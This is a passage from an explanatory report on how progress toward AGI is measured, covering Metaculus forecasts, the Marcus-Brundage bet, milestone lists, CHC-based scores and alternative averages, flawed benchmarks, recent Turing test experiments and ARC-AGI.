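Metaculus lets the question resolve when someone demonstrates a system that meets the conditions, or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it would meet them. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by majority vote. The official date is then the first day anyone publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be long before the vote.

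**How the forecast moved.** Longterm Wiki, a reference site, keeps a copy of Metaculus' forecasts from March 2026. Together with other dated copies, it gives this record of the community median, the date by which forecasters as a group see a 50% chance of success:

| Date of the forecast | Median | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | Metaculus |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | Metaculus |
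| Autumn 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Metaculus |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | Longterm Wiki |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | Metaculus |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

From July 2025 to July 2026 the median moved almost 16 months later. Part of that change may be arithmetic rather than growing pessimism about AI. In August 2025 forecasters saw a 25% chance that the date would fall before 9 January 2026. Suppose that after that day a forecaster decided no system had qualified and removed that 25% without changing anything else. The new median would be at the old 62.5% point, which is later than the old median.

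Then, between July and October 2026, the median forecast moved almost a year earlier. This may be because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that period. But forecasters could also have changed their minds about whether anyone would run the tests, or how lenient Metaculus would be.

The October forecast on Metaculus also showed a 25% chance that the date would be before 23 September 2026, which was already a month in the past. Given how the question resolves, this means forecasters saw at least a one-in-four chance that a system that would eventually qualify had already been announced.

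On the same day, the median forecast for a stricter Metaculus question about "general AI" was 8 November 2030. Headlines giving 2027 and 2030 as the year forecasters expect AGI could therefore both accurately report Metaculus forecasts.

### The Marcus-Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, published *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks and sets out a bet on them. Brundage predicts that AI will be able to do at least eight by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

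At 10-to-1 odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Marcus could sensibly have taken the bet even if he thought he would probably lose. Both promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the winner gets to decide where all $22,000 goes.

The tasks come from earlier proposals by Marcus. The bet leaves out cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and anything else that requires a body, because they didn't want it to depend on advances in hardware and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. They describe four of the tasks as things that one might expect of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. They don't label the tasks individually, but they seem to list them in that order:

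| | Task | Apparent level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new film, know when to laugh, summarize it and answer questions about the characters and plot | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
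| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language | Expert |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-level books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient people |
| 8 | Write Oscar-level screenplays | Most proficient people |
| 9 | Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Most proficient people |
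| 10 | Turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | Most proficient people |

The bet's judges have to decide whether the tasks were technically feasible at a modest cost, even if nobody has actually done them. Marcus and Brundage suggest defining a modest cost as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. AI would still get credit for a feasible task that no company had bothered with, which solves the problem of finding someone to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*. But the judges may have to rule on something nobody has tried.

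The rule about separate systems is looser than Metaculus's. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to a task, since a person wouldn't write a great screenplay without ever having seen a film. Marcus and Brundage have to agree on the judges, who can decide how general the result is and may take months and consult anyone they like.

The most common objection in the comments is that hardly any human could do tasks 7 to 9. One reader thought these tasks came closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and another wanted to join the bet on Marcus' side even if the threshold dropped to six or seven tasks.

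The threshold supports the objection. Even if an AI can do all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, Brundage still needs two of the last four to win. If it can also formalize proofs, it must still match a Pulitzer-level author, an Oscar-level screenwriter or a Nobel-level scientist. So Brundage could lose even if an AI did everything that an ordinary adult does in front of a screen, as well as the work of a good lawyer and programmer.

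This limits what the result can mean, but it doesn't make the bet a bad one. Marcus and Brundage agree that eight passes would be strong evidence of generality. They don't say that seven would be evidence against it, and a win for Marcus shouldn't be read that way. Even one of the supposedly ordinary tasks became harder when they later clarified that the obituaries must match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, which most adults could not manage.

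**Gaps that readers found.** Readers of Marcus and Brundage noticed several other problems in the terms:

- *Repeatability.* A system that usually invents cases will sometimes write a legal brief that doesn't contain any. The terms don't say how many briefs the judges should read.
- *Difficulty.* Ten thousand lines of code could be a compiler or a simple website. They can also do far more in some programming languages than in others.
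- *Disputed answers.* One reader described an argument over whether a film wants its audience to see a certain baroness as a Nazi sympathizer. People who had watched it more than five times couldn't settle it.
- *Goodhart's law.* No company has a financial interest in coaching people to pass a test of human intelligence, but AI companies do want their systems to pass this one.

Marcus responded to the point about films by saying that the judges have broad discretion. He would count "hard to say", followed by considerations on each side, as a great answer. That's sensible, and no written rule could cover every film. But if the judges have broad discretion, people will disagree about who should judge instead of about the terms.

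Marcus and Brundage revised the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns about it. They limited it to proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or a few pages of reading away from them, and set a test of 20 papers from different areas, all of which the AI must get right. They call this a softening, but the test is still strict. A system with a 95% chance of success on each paper would get all 20 right only about 36% of the time, and even at 99% it would fail almost one test in five. The mathematics task is the only one of the ten that has a sample size.

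As of late 2026, the bet is still open. In January 2025, soon after it began, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. The same page showed chances of 90% or more that AI would handle the novel and the proofs before 2030, so the forecasters' doubts were more about the other tasks and the deadline.

The tasks came up again in September 2026, when the chief executive of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. Marcus responded by citing the bet's criteria, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The society, which supports research on AGI, compared Astra's published results with many proposed tests, including the bet, and wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

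In 2026, OpenAI used Astra to formalize a proposed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. This is relevant to task 10, but the task requires 20 proofs from different areas, and this is a single proof that OpenAI chose. As AGI Society points out, a more capable internal model had produced the proof, so Astra can be credited only with formalizing it.

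For task 4, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the run used 3,336 tool calls at a list price of $571.18, which is far below the bet's cost limit. But the game paused whenever the model was thinking, and the model received the player's position as well as screenshots. The task also requires almost any new game, whereas *Portal* came out in 2007 and Astra's training data probably included a lot about it. CozyBlaze warned against treating the run as a benchmark.

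### Aráoz's "Road to AGI"

Aráoz, by contrast, calls his list a conversation starter, and it was never meant to settle a bet. Its four principles are to be simple, to concentrate on tasks rather than research methods, to put "Motivational over well-defined", and to list milestones in rough order of difficulty. Aráoz compares the list to the Millennium Prize, which offers a million dollars for the solution to each of seven mathematical problems. He hopes the list will encourage young researchers to tackle AGI one step at a time.

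Version 0.4, dated November 2026, has 82 items, and Aráoz has ticked 28 of them.

| Group | Items | Ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Toy-level | 10 | 9 |
| Digital | 9 | 4 |
| Physical | 10 | 2 |
| Athlete-level | 6 | 0 |
| Storytelling | 6 | 0 |
| Artistic | 7 | 4 |
| Social | 8 | 6 |
| Economic | 9 | 0 |
| Intimate | 9 | 2 |
| Meta-intelligence | 8 | 1 |

The items vary widely in size. One is playing tic-tac-toe, and another is Nilsson's employment test, which covers the jobs people do for pay. The same group has separate items for working the cash register at a gas station and for filling up customers' cars, both of which Nilsson's test would include.

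According to the changelog, Aráoz ticked three milestones in November 2022: the strategy game Diplomacy, a robot haircut and ongoing relationships with chatbots. In August 2026 he added the Digital group, ticked the milestones he thought now had a public result, and reordered some items. He ticked 11 more in November 2026.

The tick count partly measures when Aráoz looked for evidence. The list gained 11 ticks in three months, but at least eight of them were for achievements from before 2026. Aráoz gives a year for each achievement, and only three of the 28 are from 2026. Half of all the ticks are for achievements from 2021 or earlier, including a robot seal from 2004 and a robot musician from 2009.

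The bar exam item is in the Digital group, which Aráoz added more than three years after GPT-4 passed the exam. If he wrote the item then, its outcome was already known, so it can't count as a successful prediction.

**A sample of the ticks.** The evidence behind the ticks ranges from world-famous matches to nothing anyone could look up.

| Item | Credited to | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
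| Beats humans at chess | IBM, 1997 | Well evidenced | Deep Blue beat the world champion in a public match |
| Beats humans at go | DeepMind, 2016 | Well evidenced | AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in public |
| Passes a bar exam | GPT-4, 2023 | Well evidenced | The serious dispute was over its percentile |
| Cuts a person's hair | Stuff Made Here, 2020 | Arguable | An engineer filmed a robot cutting his own hair |
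| Responds empathically | A medical study, 2023 | Arguable | The study concerned written replies to patients' questions |
| Trains a random dog to sit | Companion, 2020 | Arguable | "Random" calls for a sample of dogs, and the entry only names a company |
| Discusses strategy and adds value | Claude Opus 5, 2026 | Arguable | The entry names a model but no conversation or result |
| Befriends a human | Replika, 2023 | Degenerate | The condition is to talk at least monthly for two years, which could describe a bank's chatbot |
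| Earns empathy by being cute | Paro, 2004 | Degenerate | A stuffed animal can do this |
| Makes art that sells for over $100,000 | Chromie Squiggle #9, 2021 | Degenerate | A short program draws the picture from random numbers |

The last of these is a non-fungible token, or NFT, a record of ownership on a blockchain. The artist wrote rules for drawing a colourful squiggle, and the program follows them. It doesn't learn, and it makes only the choices the artist built in. The price reflects what collectors would pay for the token, so it is poor evidence of the program's artistic ability.

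Better evidence for the same item already existed. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a neural network, for $432,500. So the item was arguably met as written, even though it was ticked off for the wrong work. But as with Racter's book, buyers may have paid for the novelty of a work made by a computer. A better criterion would have required that buyers not know how the work was made.

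The "discuss strategy" claim, by contrast, is probably true, since many people find chatbots useful for planning. But many people said the same about models from 2023, and the entry gives no reason for assigning the milestone to Claude Opus 5 and 2026. The same goes for "discuss philosophy meaningfully", which Aráoz credits to Grok without naming a version. Neither entry includes a test result that a reader who disagreed could examine.

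The friendship item, on the other hand, has exact numbers, but they measure contact, not friendship. The unticked items about cryptocurrency also measure the wrong thing. They require an AI to create a currency worth at least a million dollars for more than six months, and speculators could bring that about for no good reason.

Aráoz's list is loose, but some of its unticked items are quite well defined. One requires an AI to run an online service at a profit for a year without human help, and it needs little more than a minimum profit and a rule about who pays the starting costs. The list also includes comedy, childcare and jazz, which researchers rarely test and which matter to people who will never read a benchmark. A student could pick an item and start work on it right away. Aráoz gives a name and a year for each tick, publishes his changes, invites corrections by email and links to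 discussions on Hacker News and Reddit, which makes it fairly easy to argue with him.

The list can't settle that argument, though, because most items don't say how often a system must succeed or whom it should be compared with. Two honest people could tick different boxes based on the same evidence. For the same reason, nobody could safely bet on how many boxes will be ticked by 2030, or write the list into a contract.

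The Millennium Prize is both motivating and precise, though Aráoz treats these as competing goals. A newspaper can describe each problem in a sentence, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, publishes exact problem statements and rules for accepting a solution. Aráoz could likewise keep "AI that can discuss strategy with a human and add value" on the front page and link it to a criterion like the one with 200 business owners.

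## Adding items up: scores and percentages

Aráoz has ticked 28 of the 82 items on his list, or 34%. This percentage counts tic-tac-toe as much as Nilsson's employment test, so it doesn't mean that AI is a third of the way to AGI.

Combining separate passes into a percentage assumes that each item is weighted by its importance and that a point for hearing represents as much ability as a point for reasoning. Averaging also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

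The Knoxville group made all of these assumptions in 2012 when it suggested measuring progress by the share of competency areas a system covers, such as 25, 50 or 90 percent. The roadmap has 14 areas, so a system that covers perception, movement and five others would score 50 percent. A system that covers reasoning, communication and five others would score the same, although the two might have little in common. The score also depends on what counts as covering an area, since each one has several parts.

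### An intelligence test for machines

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more detailed percentage. It defines AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and takes its list of abilities from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement.

Their source is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists gave people many kinds of tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this model. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*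 (2026), one standard list has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch.

They arranged the rest into ten abilities worth 10 points each, then divided each ability's points among narrower ones.

| Ability | Something a tester might ask | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Does making a sandwich take longer than baking bread? | 8 | 9 |
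| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the end of a novel draft from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't make up facts | 4 | 4 |
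| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quickly choose the larger of two numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some of the pass conditions are exact. To earn a point for chemistry, a model needs the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam, a college-level test for American high-school students. Science is worth two points, so a model gets both by passing any two of physics, chemistry and biology. To get all three writing points, it needs at least 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an admission test for graduate school. The tester also has to check that the model hasn't memorized the answers.

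Other conditions are mostly examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade models by hand using the best tests available. Different graders could therefore reach different totals. A score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" educated person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree requires. Someone who never learned calculus would lose two points.

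### What a point is worth

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the abilities equal weights to reward breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. How they divided the abilities also affects the total. They split long-term storage and retrieval, which is one ability in the list of 16, into two abilities worth 20 points together. If they had kept it as one and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would have scored 61% and GPT-4 28%.

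*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers a more drastic alternative. It also draws on CHC theory, but keeps only five areas and gives half the total score to sensorimotor ability. A system without a body could then never score above 50%, however well it reasoned.

The points are also hard to compare. Speech recognition is worth four points, as much as science and history together, but transcribing a talk doesn't obviously take as much intelligence as knowing both subjects. The cap of 10 points per ability does prevent superhuman skill in one ability, such as mathematics, from hiding a weakness in another.

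One weakness can also lower a model's score in several places. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, and Laura Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual reasoning test when given the puzzles as text. They suspect that the models' remaining trouble with reasoning comes mostly from poor visual perception. GPT-5 lost two points for inductive reasoning, four for visual and cross-modal working memory, and five for visual perception, reasoning and scanning, so better vision might recover up to 11 of its 43 missing points.

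The missing points also don't represent equal amounts of work. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary research and engineering can probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a breakthrough about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models. If they are right, a model's score could rise quickly to 90% and then stay there until someone makes that breakthrough. So their article's subtitle, which says the framework suggests "we're already halfway to AGI", shouldn't be read as a statement about time.

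Khoja separately forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

The 95% threshold avoids much of the problem with averaging. A model above 95% has lost fewer than five points altogether, so it must have earned more than half the points for every ability. A model at exactly 90% could still have no long-term memory.

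### Disputes over the tests

Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure each ability separately, so they warn against "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For instance, a model with no long-term memory can compensate by keeping a very long text in its working memory. They don't count this as memory storage, and GPT-5 scored zero on that ability.

The forum post *a bad definition of agi* objects that the test has no clear rule for what counts as a contortion. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is arguably using a strength in writing to cover for a weakness in logic, yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows this. The post also argues that the test assumes a mind must be a single unit, like a person's. A system whose parts are intelligent only in combination could fail if the testers switched some of them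 off.

The paper rejects the memory workaround because long contexts are expensive and don't scale to work that builds up over days or weeks, and because searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience. These are good reasons to doubt this workaround, but they don't provide a general rule, since the paper allows search for questions about current affairs and forbids it for common sense. Testers could avoid much of the dispute by asking the system about a conversation a month later, setting a cost limit, and allowing any method of remembering.

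A reader in a forum thread on *A Definition of AGI* gave a DeepSeek model some of the paper's visual examples without the images. The model answered one correctly in two out of three attempts, apparently using prior knowledge and clues in the question. The reader also estimated that about 30% of the problems came from Advanced Placement exams from around 2014, which are probably in the training data.

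Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate both problems. They say solving the examples doesn't prove a system has the ability, and they tell testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. A tester who ignores this advice and uses only the printed examples could easily give a model too many points.

Aguilera Briones argues more broadly that, although the psychological theory fixes the list of abilities, scorers still decide how to adapt the human tests, what memory a system may use, and how to weight and combine the results. The definition also doesn't settle whether it is enough for a system to do a task when prompted.

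In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reused the published scores in November 2026. The 57% is the score for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so quoting it as a measure of AI in late 2026 would be a mistake.

### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A scores 57 out of 100 on each of ten abilities, while system B scores 95 on six of them and 0 on the other four. Both average 57, but A's minimum score is 57 and B's is 0. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is also 57 for A and 0 for B, because a single zero makes the product zero.

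| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 57 on everything | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| B: 95 on six, 0 on four | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| B after its zeros rise to 10 | 61 | 39 | 10 |

The average suits separate tasks that each need one ability. If the scores are success rates and the tasks are spread evenly across the abilities, A and B will complete the same number of tasks. The minimum suits an acceptance criterion where any failure is disqualifying, but only progress on the weakest ability can raise it. The geometric mean favors balanced scores and still counts every ability, so it is more useful for tracking a system whose weaknesses are gradually improving.

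An employer who needs only B's six strengths should still choose B. If a job requires all ten abilities to work in sequence, even A would finish it only about 0.4% of the time, assuming each ability succeeds 57% of the time, independently of the others.

### Fourati's alternative to the average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the plain average lets strengths hide failures that should rule out generality. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For ten scores, the formula is:

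((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores matter more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, and as *p* approaches minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives the area under the curve (AUC).

His figures for the two models are below, along with the same calculation for A and B. He used an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5.

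| System | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| A | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| B | 57 | 34 | 0 | 0 | about 15 |

Unlike the average, the measure separates A from B. It would also reward developers for working on the worst gap. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0% to 30%, its average would gain only three points, but Fourati finds that its AUC would increase substantially.

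GPT-5's score of 16 depends on the size of a constant that Fourati substitutes for zeros. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its true geometric mean is 0. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant so that a single zero doesn't make the whole score 0. With a constant 100 times smaller, the 16 would be about 10.

The AUC depends much less on that constant, but a system with nine perfect scores and one zero would still get just under 40%. Whether such a severe penalty is fair depends on whether the missing ability is essential. A blind professor might score zero for visual processing, but few people would say she lacked general intelligence. A severe penalty makes more sense for long-term memory, because a worker who forgot everything overnight could do few jobs alone.

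Fourati supports his approach with evidence that people who do well on some abilities tend to do well on others. But this doesn't show that a machine needs the same balance. He also applies stricter averages within each ability, which lowers GPT-5's auditory score from 60% to nearly zero because it has no points for phonetic coding, rhythm or musical judgement. However, many people who can't keep a beat still understand speech well.

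As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, are closer to 24% than to 58%. Two versions scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak evidence because designers can make a benchmark as hard as they like, so 18% on one scale doesn't confirm 24% on another. Fourati acknowledges that no single number can capture general intelligence, and he recommends reporting the ordinary average as well.

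### A countdown without a formula

Alan Thompson, an AI consultant and commentator, publishes a running percentage of progress toward AGI in *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*. He defines AGI as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, including in the physical world. He expects it to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, among other tasks.

| Date | Countdown | News attached to the value |
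|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 61% | Tesla presents a new humanoid robot |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI announces its o3 model |
| April 2025 | 94% | 1X shows its NEO robot working in a home |
| November 2025 | 96% | Google DeepMind describes a way for models to keep learning |
| July 2026 | 98% | Google DeepMind releases a model that controls whole humanoid robots |

Thompson explains the changes in words, but in these entries he doesn't assign points to milestones or apply a formula. He seems to decide the size of each step by judgement. He raised the countdown from 84% to 88% after the o3 announcement. Three months earlier, he had written, based on videos from the maker of the NEO robot, that it entered an unfamiliar house and made coffee, but he left the percentage unchanged. If he accepted that claim, the robot had met one of his physical tests.

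In February 2025 he predicted that the countdown would reach 100% as soon as humanoid robots were combined with models that handle several kinds of input. Later entries describe several such robots, but the value has risen only slowly. At the pace of 2024, when it rose from 64% to 88%, it would have reached 100% by the middle of 2025. According to the entry for 98%, the new model could screw in a light bulb only 36% of the time, and the furniture test remains open. It is unclear what the last 2% consists of.

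In October 2025, published estimates put AI at 24%, 57% and 95% of the way to AGI. Thompson's 95% was the highest, even though he also requires AGI to have a body. His countdown is a useful dated log of AI news with links to the evidence, but its percentages can't be compared with the others, and nobody else could reproduce them.

### Reporting a profile

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score could mislead, and recommend publishing a system's score for each ability alongside it. Khoja and Hiscott write that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which fits poorly with an average. People still tend to quote the total. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd cites GPT-5's total of 57% when discussing whether AGI has arrived, although he also mentions the separate abilities.

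Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, names ten cognitive abilities: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Under the plan, testers would give an AI and a representative sample of people the same tasks for these abilities, then see where the AI falls in the human range. Google announced the framework in March 2026 along with a competition to build the tests.

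Scores are easier to interpret when they compare a system with people, as Levels of AGI does. Scores of 60% for hearing and 60% for reasoning may represent very different achievements, but "better than 60% of adults" means the same thing for both. The two abilities may still not be equally important, and a profile of separate scores lets readers decide how much each one matters. A company that wants transcripts can look at GPT-5's hearing score, and one that wants an assistant for a six-month project can see that GPT-5 has no long-term memory.

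A profile can't always rank two systems, and it can't show whether a milestone has been met unless someone adds a rule, such as requiring at least 80% on every ability or only on those a particular job needs. Critics could dispute the rule, but they could argue directly about which abilities it should require instead of trying to work out the individual scores behind an average.

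## After a pass: saturation, faulty tests and revised criteria

Suppose the laundry robot passes its test by putting clean, folded clothes in the right drawers in 19 homes out of 20. People could accept that it can do the laundry. They could also find a fault in the test, for example that the company knew the addresses in advance and practised on the same washing machines. Or they could accept the result but still change the criterion, because the robot ruins wool and none of the test hampers contained any.

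Nobody can tell from the score alone which response is right, so observers need other evidence.

| Response | What supports it | In the laundry test |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the ability | Success carries over to new items and slightly different conditions | The robot does just as well in 20 more homes |
| Reject the test | Wrong answers in the key, leaked items or bad scoring | The robot does much worse in homes the company didn't know about |
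| Replace the criterion | The result holds up, but the system lacks an ability people expected to come with it | The robot succeeds everywhere until someone hands it a sweater |

More than one response to a pass can be right for the same test. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Researchers then need a harder test to compare them, even if the old one was sound and the systems really have the ability it tests.

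### Faulty tests in programming and mathematics

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A system completes a task if its code passes the project's automated tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. That is 16% of the whole set. The rate is probably lower among the other tasks, because OpenAI chose to audit the ones that gave models trouble.

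OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training, which raises scores, whereas faulty tests lower the scores of capable systems. A model that remembers a project's official solution might even pass a task whose tests reject other correct answers. A very high score could therefore be a sign of memory, and OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability.

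FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Tier 4, the hardest tier, now has 43 problems instead of 50.

Errors like these can hide saturation. If 10 of 50 problems had wrong answers in the key, a perfect mathematician would score 80%, and observers would think that a fifth of the problems were still too hard. A system that scored 90% would be suspicious, because it could only have done so by giving some of the wrong answers. (Epoch's 42% covers every error that the update addressed, so it doesn't show how far the old key held scores down.)

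OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model of that name "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Astra then solved the tier's last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had corrected the problems before Astra's result, so nobody can easily accuse it of adjusting the test to suit the outcome.

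Science News reports that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to the test data while developing its earlier model o3. Success on newly written problems would therefore be more convincing than another high score on the same set, although this access doesn't show that Astra had seen the answers.

### The Turing test after machines passed it

When Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, he predicted that in about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions.

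The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen released the best-known modern result in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* has since published it. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the set-up. Nearly 500 undergraduates and paid online volunteers took part. The judge used a split screen to chat with a human and an AI at the same time, for five minutes in the main experiments and 15 in a replication. Some models received a "persona" prompt, which told them to adopt a particular human character and writing style.

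| System | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Judges who could only guess would pick the machine as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time because it showed more of the signs of humanity they were looking for than the actual humans did. Llama 3.1, at 56%, was closer to chance and in that sense gave the more accurate imitation.

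This is one reason few researchers treated the result as decisive. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) points out that a standard Turing test can't show whether a machine passed because it responds like a human or because the judge failed to notice the differences. It suggests running the test in reverse as well, with both people and AI systems as judges. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Science* that the test reflects human assumptions more than true intelligence.

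Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". The models won by making the sort of mistakes a person would make, not by knowing a lot, which people now expect of machines. He also thinks the models' worse results without a persona prompt suggest that they can act human but are less able to work out what that requires.

A later experiment in Finland weakens that last point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the game that human players received and asked it to write its own prompt. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. They had predicted that Finnish judges would beat chance, because models see relatively little everyday Finnish in training. In 36 games, 17 judges picked correctly, 16 picked wrongly and 3 were undecided.

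The sample is too small to show that the judges performed at chance. Their score for correct answers minus wrong ones was 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, but with 36 judges the 95% margin of error is about ±0.33. The true score could therefore be high enough that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

In 58 of the 178 rounds, judges based their decisions on language cues such as slang and typing errors, and they were wrong far more often than right. One judge cited a missing comma and a Finnish equivalent of "gonna". Judges did better when they probed the known weaknesses of language models or asked about personal experiences. So some judges failed because they used bad methods, and a better-informed panel might have identified the same model.

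Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test shows whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social group. They cite an experiment with rock climbers in which a model used the slang and got the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. On this view, the result depends on the group as well as the machine, so no single pass could settle whether machines are intelligent.

Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, accepts that machines can now pass the test but still defends it, rejecting the common complaint that it is just about fooling people. He traces this complaint and five others largely to Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, who reinterpreted Turing's idea. A commenter on the forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* wants stricter conditions before anyone says that AI has passed.

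The result shows that a suitably prompted model can pass as human in a short text chat, which matters for fraud whether or not the model is intelligent. But there is good reason to stop using the test as a threshold for general intelligence, since ELIZA fooled almost a quarter of judges with a set of simple rules.

### ARC-AGI, a series of tests built to be replaced

The Turing test became famous as a single threshold for machine intelligence, and people disagreed for decades about what a pass would mean. By contrast, the makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that began with Chollet's work on learning efficiency, expect to replace each version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes the goal as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and calls this gap "definitionally a moving target".

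Each task in ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds per task. The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

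OpenAI's o3 then did much better than earlier models, but it cost between about $30 and $3,000 per task, depending on the setting, according to Science News. ARC Prize later verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task.

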